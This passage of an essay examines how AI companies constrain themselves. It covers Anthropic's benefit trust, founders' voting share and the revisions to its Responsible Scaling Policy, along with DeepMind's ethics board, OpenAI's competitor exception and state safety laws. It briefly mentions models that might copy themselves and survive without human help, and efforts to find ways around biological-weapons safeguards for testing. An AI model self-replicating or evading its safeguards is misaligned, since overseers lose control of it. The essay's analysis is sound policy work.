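If shareholders can abolish a trust, it binds them only until they choose to do so. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, a database that uses AI to check its entries, this required 75 percent of the voting shares, with some shares excluded, until November 2025, though there was an alternative route through the founders and holders of preferred stock. The entry says the threshold then rose to 85 percent, which let holders of slightly more than 15 percent block any attempt. The company's certificate gave other shareholders no way to override the trust when loops examined it in October 2026, but he presumed that the unpublished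 trust agreement still did.

Fried and Reiter saw the investors' power as the best feature of the design. They expected trustees who could lose their positions to steer the company but back off if investors objected strongly. The early critics disliked the trust because investors had this power. The two sides disagree about how far anyone should be able to go against investors. If the trust exists to refuse an extremely profitable but dangerous product, investors will probably be most united against it when it is most needed.

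The public offering seems to have moved this power from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, and these shares vote only on a few matters. Because the founders need their employees' help to overrule the trust, it restrains them more firmly than a rule they could change by themselves, as the Sejm changed its standing orders. Anthropic's employees have not had to make this choice. They might side with the founders, as OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board, or they might refuse, since many of them presumably joined because they care about safety.

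### The founders' share

While the trust was gaining seats, the founders were seeking more voting power for themselves. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan was meant to insulate them from shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The company then asked shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

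The founders' control comes from a single share with no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors. All the shares open to the public carry the other 49.9 percent, however many the company sells. The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Since another block of 847 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, the founders own something like 10 percent. If they keep their pledges to give away 80 percent of their holdings, they will own about 2 percent and still have a majority of the votes.

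Anthropic's case closely matches Elster's example of the property clause, whose makers expected to lose their majority. Anthropic's founders feared the future greed of the new shareholders, but did not say that they feared their own. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be right, but this is the kind of claim to speak for the long run that Elster thought no group could make for itself. Unlike the descendants of the American framers, the investors at least knew the terms before they bought.

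The founders also limited one another. The share belongs to a company that the seven own together, and a majority of them must agree on how to vote it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Dario Amodei therefore cannot outvote the shareholders unless enough of the other founders join him. Each founder gave up the chance of sole control in exchange for the other six doing the same.

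The founders' voting share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. The trust's power has no expiry date, and the company's public purpose will still apply if someone else gains control of the trust's share. Because the board cannot divide until the founders' voting share lapses, the founders will never serve under the staggered board with that share intact, which makes this a very clear case of binding successors.

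Anthropic's investors have both accepted and imposed limits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12 percent and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Most of Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but the founders have a strong reason to sell more AI if they need that $30 billion. In an ordinary year, this funding condition may restrain them more than the trust does.

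The company's public purpose offers only loose guidance in such a conflict. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests, the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI, but this duty does not set how much each should count. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as giving the company "wiggle room". Fried thought in June that the structure had not yet faced a real test, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

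### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the London AI company DeepMind, wanted to restrain its buyer, so they made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. *Time* magazine reported in 2024 that Google had also promised them not to use their technology for military purposes or surveillance.

Once Google owned DeepMind, it was in the position of Eve in Elster's game, because it no longer needed the founders' agreement to do as it liked. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the ethics board met once, in 2015, and achieved nothing. The founders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google ended the talks in 2021.

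The founders had some power, because they could have resigned and taken colleagues with them. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. This gave him more influence over Google's AI than an ethics board would have, but Google can remove him. He may also have changed his mind about what he wanted to prevent. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to develop weapons or certain surveillance technology, and Hassabis was one of the two executives who signed the announcement.

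A stronger contract might have bound Google for longer, though perhaps not when it mattered most. Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades any quarrels stayed private. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand. It later spun off its ice cream business.

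### Founders, investors, acquirers and successors

Sorted by whose choices they mainly limit, the provisions have fared as follows:

| Mainly limits | Provision | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival | Never publicly invoked; dropped by 2026 |
| Founders | OpenAI's nonprofit control | Failed to keep Altman out in 2023; survived in a new form in 2025 |
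| Founders and investors | Anthropic's trust | No known conflict with the founders |
| Investors | OpenAI's cap on profits | Removed in 2025 |
| Investors | Anthropic's founders' share | In force since the 2026 share sale |
| Acquirers | DeepMind's ethics board | Lapsed after one meeting |
| Successors | Anthropic's staggered board | Begins after the founders' share lapses |

Seip's remark that politicians only want to bind others would be too harsh on these founders. OpenAI's founders chose to start a charity rather than an ordinary company, and Anthropic's gave a majority of their board seats to people with no stake in the profits. But the limits on founders held up best where lifting them required the consent of someone with different interests. For example, California's attorney general, unlike OpenAI's employees, owned no shares in the company. OpenAI could drop its promise to assist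 a rival without anyone's consent.

Altman, the Amodeis and Hassabis wrote rules for their successors, but they still run the organisations they founded. There have been hardly any successors, so it is still unknown how well the rules bind them.

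## Safety pledges that AI companies can revise

AI companies have made many promises about testing their models, delaying releases and refusing certain uses. They usually publish these promises as policies, which they can rewrite as freely as OpenAI dropped its promise to help a safer rival. By Hobbes's reasoning, such promises do not bind the companies. But other people may rely on a promise that its maker can revise, and the maker may have good or bad reasons for revising it.

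### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example, because the company has kept every version public. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own requirements for security and release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements.

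Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model narrowly missed the warning level, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

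In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, for "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In such an emergency, it would consult governments before loosening its rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

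Anthropic had therefore named both the temptation and the act it wanted to prevent, as Ulysses did. But its board could change the policy without anyone else's consent, as long as it first consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Some of the changes were minor clarifications. These affected how much the policy demanded of the company:

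| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular testing every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Looser |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Looser |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and public safety goals added | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
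| April 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions, but may show the unredacted reports to fewer staff | Mixed |

Some of the early changes came just as the old rule was becoming inconvenient. Anthropic admitted that, before it doubled the interval between tests, it had finished one round three days late, and said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It narrowed the insider rule in the month it first put level 3 safeguards into effect. It explained that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected this danger. Both explanations are plausible, and neither change did much damage by itself.

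The change in how Anthropic treated rivals was more important. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said in a footnote that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. It promised to admit how high that total was and to press the American government to regulate. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules because of someone else's recklessness only in an extreme emergency, but by May 2025 the conduct of an ordinary competitor could be enough.

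In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons. First, the company's tests were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

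Competition linked these reasons. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

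Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. It did keep some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has or will soon have such a model and no competitor will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
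| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

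### The threshold arrives

Anthropic says it reached the threshold for AI research nine months after the rewrite. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency normally each grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times.

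Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions of the S-1 filing that Anthropic made before selling shares. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

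Outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR could not publish some of the material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

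The consequences would have been different under the 2025 policy. It required, at a minimum, security that could stop a state from stealing any model able to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic also promised not to train such a model without the required safeguards. The 2026 policy recommends that level of security for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports for outside review. The comparison is not exact, because the 2025 rule concerned what a model could do, and Anthropic said in November that its newest released model had not met the current threshold.

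Nonbinding plans can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding more ways around the company's biological-weapons safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic met the goal in October 2026. But better testing also improves the product, so a goal that required the company to give up revenue would be a harder test of a nonbinding plan.

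### Temptation or second thoughts

Waldron would ask whether Anthropic gave in to a temptation it had foreseen or honestly came to believe that its promise was a mistake. The main evidence for temptation is that the 2023 policy anticipated a race against less careful rivals and ruled out their conduct as an excuse, so competition alone was not new information. The cost of keeping the promise had also risen. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's finances, starting from a valuation of about $4 billion in 2023.

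Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. He also wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had been arguing for the change for about a year. On the forum LessWrong, where the piece was also posted, commenters quoted an earlier report in which he had suggested that voluntary commitments include escape clauses, in case a less careful company was close to building more capable models. Karnofsky, at least, had therefore made the argument before the promise became hard to keep. Another commenter replied that Karnofsky, through his marriage, and Dario Amodei both stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic sold shares.

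Some of Anthropic's reasons do look like things it learned. In 2023 it could hardly have known how ambiguous the tests would be. It also rejected an easier way out, keeping the promise to pause but defining the higher levels so weakly that it would never have to. It changed the policy before the threshold was reached, but that is weak evidence of a calm decision. In Elster's example of discounting, the person who planned to wait for the larger reward was ready to change plans days before the smaller one came within reach. A company can likewise drop a commitment well before it faces the temptation the commitment was meant to guard against.

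On this evidence, the people who wrote the new policy probably believed in it, but they came to that belief under the pressure that the old policy was supposed to withstand. Other evidence could help separate sincere belief from the effect of that pressure. Anthropic could publish the advice of its financially disinterested trustees. Internal documents might show whether staff made the same arguments before competition became so intense. If rivals adopted strong safeguards and Anthropic then delayed a profitable model to match them, as it has promised, its belief that a pause is useless only when others keep going would look sincere.

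The delay Waldron proposes as a remedy for panic would also have been useful. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, and the current one allows it to publish them on the same day. If the company had to announce any loosening six months ahead, staff and trustees would have time to object, and a change made in a rush to release a particular model would take effect too late for that release.

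### Google's list and OpenAI's clause

Google had already been tempted by military work when it made its pledge. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it replaced the list with principles of weighing benefits against foreseeable risks and respecting international law and human rights. It argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

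Google may have honestly changed its mind. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led many people who had opposed military work to reconsider. But the list had been written to rule out military contracts, and these had become more valuable. We might learn more from Google's conduct under the new principles than from its reasons for adopting them. If it turned down a lucrative contract because the work would harm democracy, the argument about democracies would look less like an excuse. Outsiders would find such a refusal hard to observe, however, and Google no longer has a simple rule that they could catch it breaking.

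OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, it has included an exception that lets the company adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

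A company that uses this clause keeps its word, so the question is how well the clause itself guards against temptation. OpenAI plainly foresaw the pressure and decided to yield to it within limits. That is more candid than an absolute promise that its makers expect to revise. But the limits leave a lot of room. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI requires 80 when a careless rival releases a system at 30. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, it could lower its requirement to 31 and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, while losing customers to the rival.

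### What the pledges made possible

Holmes would ask what these promises enabled people to do. Anthropic says its policy pushed staff to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says such frameworks helped shape early laws. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, but the filters still work and the laws remain in force.

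Trust is different, because people who trust a promise rely on it to last. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had complained to Anthropic's employees that the company was pushing AI forward. According to the commenter, employees answered more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, and said that critics should hold the company to it. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen.

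If these accounts are right, Anthropic was in a better position than Eve in the game of promises, because it was trusted without giving up the ability to change its mind. That can work once, but it makes the next promise less valuable. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If so, more careful companies will also find it harder to convince staff or governments that they mean what they say.

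### What state laws add

Two American states now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must follow the framework they publish, report critical safety incidents (usually within 15 days), and not mislead the public about whether they are complying. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

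New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that it covers developers above the same revenue level, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

California's law gives a published promise some of the force that Shapiro described, but only until the company changes it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, and a new model fails. The company would break the law by releasing the model anyway, but it can release it legally if it rewrites the framework first. It then has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The only improvement over how the Polish Sejm treated its standing orders is that the company must explain the change. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and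 does not require anyone to pause.

Developers also have some choice over which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic meets the states' requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California may therefore be unable to enforce some of the policy's promises. The fines are small, too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.001% of its cash, and bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

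### Slowing down together

Founders who say they cannot slow down alone often call for rules that apply to everyone. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. With invented numbers, one company's results might be as follows, and the other's are the mirror image:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

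Here each company prefers to slow down if the other does, so conditional promises like Anthropic's could be enough if each could check what the other was doing. But suppose a company that raced alone would capture the whole market and get 5 instead of 3. Each would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, and both would end up with 2 instead of 4. Even companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would need someone to enforce the agreement.

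The companies may not be able to write that agreement themselves. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

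Asking the government for a law is safer. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together for legislation even if they hope it will hurt their rivals. The subscribers will presumably have to show that the leaders agreed with one another, not just that they supported the same policy in public.

Companies have also made promises alongside governments. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed therefore gave up little, and they could not count on two of their largest competitors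 to make the same promises.

Such calls may mean that founders would accept restraint if their rivals accepted it too. The laws in California and New York give this reading some support, because they apply to the largest developers, including those that asked for regulation, and mostly exempt small ones. Anthropic also recommends that outside bodies judge whether every leading developer's safety case is adequate. It recommends that regulators spare smaller companies unnecessary work, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to keep newcomers out.

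The other reading, Seip's, is that the founders mainly want to restrain their competitors. A company that is ahead gains if everyone slows down. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that it must use AI to speed up its own research or lose to its rivals, and that it would let independent evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The transparency laws that Anthropic has championed also require less than it was already publishing, so they add little burden for Anthropic and more for competitors that disclose less. None of this proves bad faith, since a company that really could not slow down alone would behave in much the same way.

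A company would give better evidence by supporting a rule that would hurt it before its rivals. Anthropic has already promised to delay if it alone has a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained, but its board can repeal that promise. If Anthropic campaigned for a law that put the same duty on whichever company was in the lead, it would be asking the government to restrain Anthropic itself whenever it led.
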